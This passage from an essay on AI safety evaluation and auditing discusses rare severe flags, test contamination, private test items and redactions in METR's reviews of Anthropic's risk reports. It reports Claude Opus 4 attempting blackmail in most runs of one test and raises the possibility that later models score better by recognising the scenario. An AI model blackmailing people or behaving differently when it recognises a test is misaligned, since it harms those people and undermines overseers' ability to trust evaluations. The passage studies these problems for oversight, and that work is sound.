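Sampling works badly for rare, serious behaviours. GPT-5.6 Sol received a severe flag on 0.135% of OpenAI's coding tasks, so a sample of 580 tasks would contain less than one such flag on average. To measure a trend in events this rare, developers need large reruns or tests that concentrate on risky situations. The expense is easiest to justify when a company plans to cite the trend as a reason to relax a safeguard.

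Publishing test items may let later models learn the answers or recognise the scenarios. Exame reports that Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96 of 100 runs of one well-known test setup, while several later Claude models never did so in the original evaluation. Anthropic cautioned that earlier knowledge of the test might have influenced the results. Some of the fall may therefore reflect familiarity with the scenario, which would not prevent blackmail in an unfamiliar one.

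Developers can keep the test questions private and still publish most of the data a reader needs for statistical analysis. Each row of results would list a coded item number, the task group, the model snapshot, the configuration and the outcome. A reader could then pair the versions item by item, apply McNemar's test and calculate separate slopes without seeing the questions. The reader still couldn't judge whether the questions measure what the developer claims, so an outside evaluator should inspect a random sample. Running a few new scenarios on both the old and new versions would help show whether familiarity with the test explains an improvement.

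### Hazardous details and commercial secrets

Some results could help an attacker even if the test questions stay private. A detailed breakdown might reveal which step of building a weapon the model helps with most, or which wording gets past a safeguard. A developer can publish such results in broader groups and give the detailed ones to a qualified auditor. Each group should be narrow enough that gains in some of its results do not hide losses in others, and the auditor can check this.

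Commercial secrecy is a harder problem because the withheld facts may be the ones that explain a trend. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed in November that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks to faster progress and some findings that had strongly informed METR's conclusions about risk.

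Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that Chan and Huamani reproduce. He argued that revealing what drives the speedup would expose commercially sensitive information and show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He also accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. His argument is stronger for the methods behind the acceleration than for the size and uncertainty of a slope, which Anthropic already publishes for its capability index. A company can also express compute relative to an undisclosed starting point, so that readers can see the effect of a tenfold increase without learning how much compute the company used.

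Auditors can partly make up for what the public cannot see, depending on the terms of their access. Anthropic could veto the October review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. For the November review, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether it had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, similarly states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

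An auditor could make the same kind of statement about trends, confirming whether the pooled and within-model slopes have the same sign, whether excluded models or runs would change the conclusion, and whether the tested configuration matches the deployed one. These answers would reveal very little about a company's methods. External review can also improve the public document. In its May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR expected the company to update the public version in line with changes the review anticipated.

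Readers of an auditor's statement still have to trust a judgement they cannot reproduce, and a company that can veto publication can hide an unfavourable judgement from them. Before the auditor sees the results, its contract should therefore guarantee its right to publish its answers to these questions.
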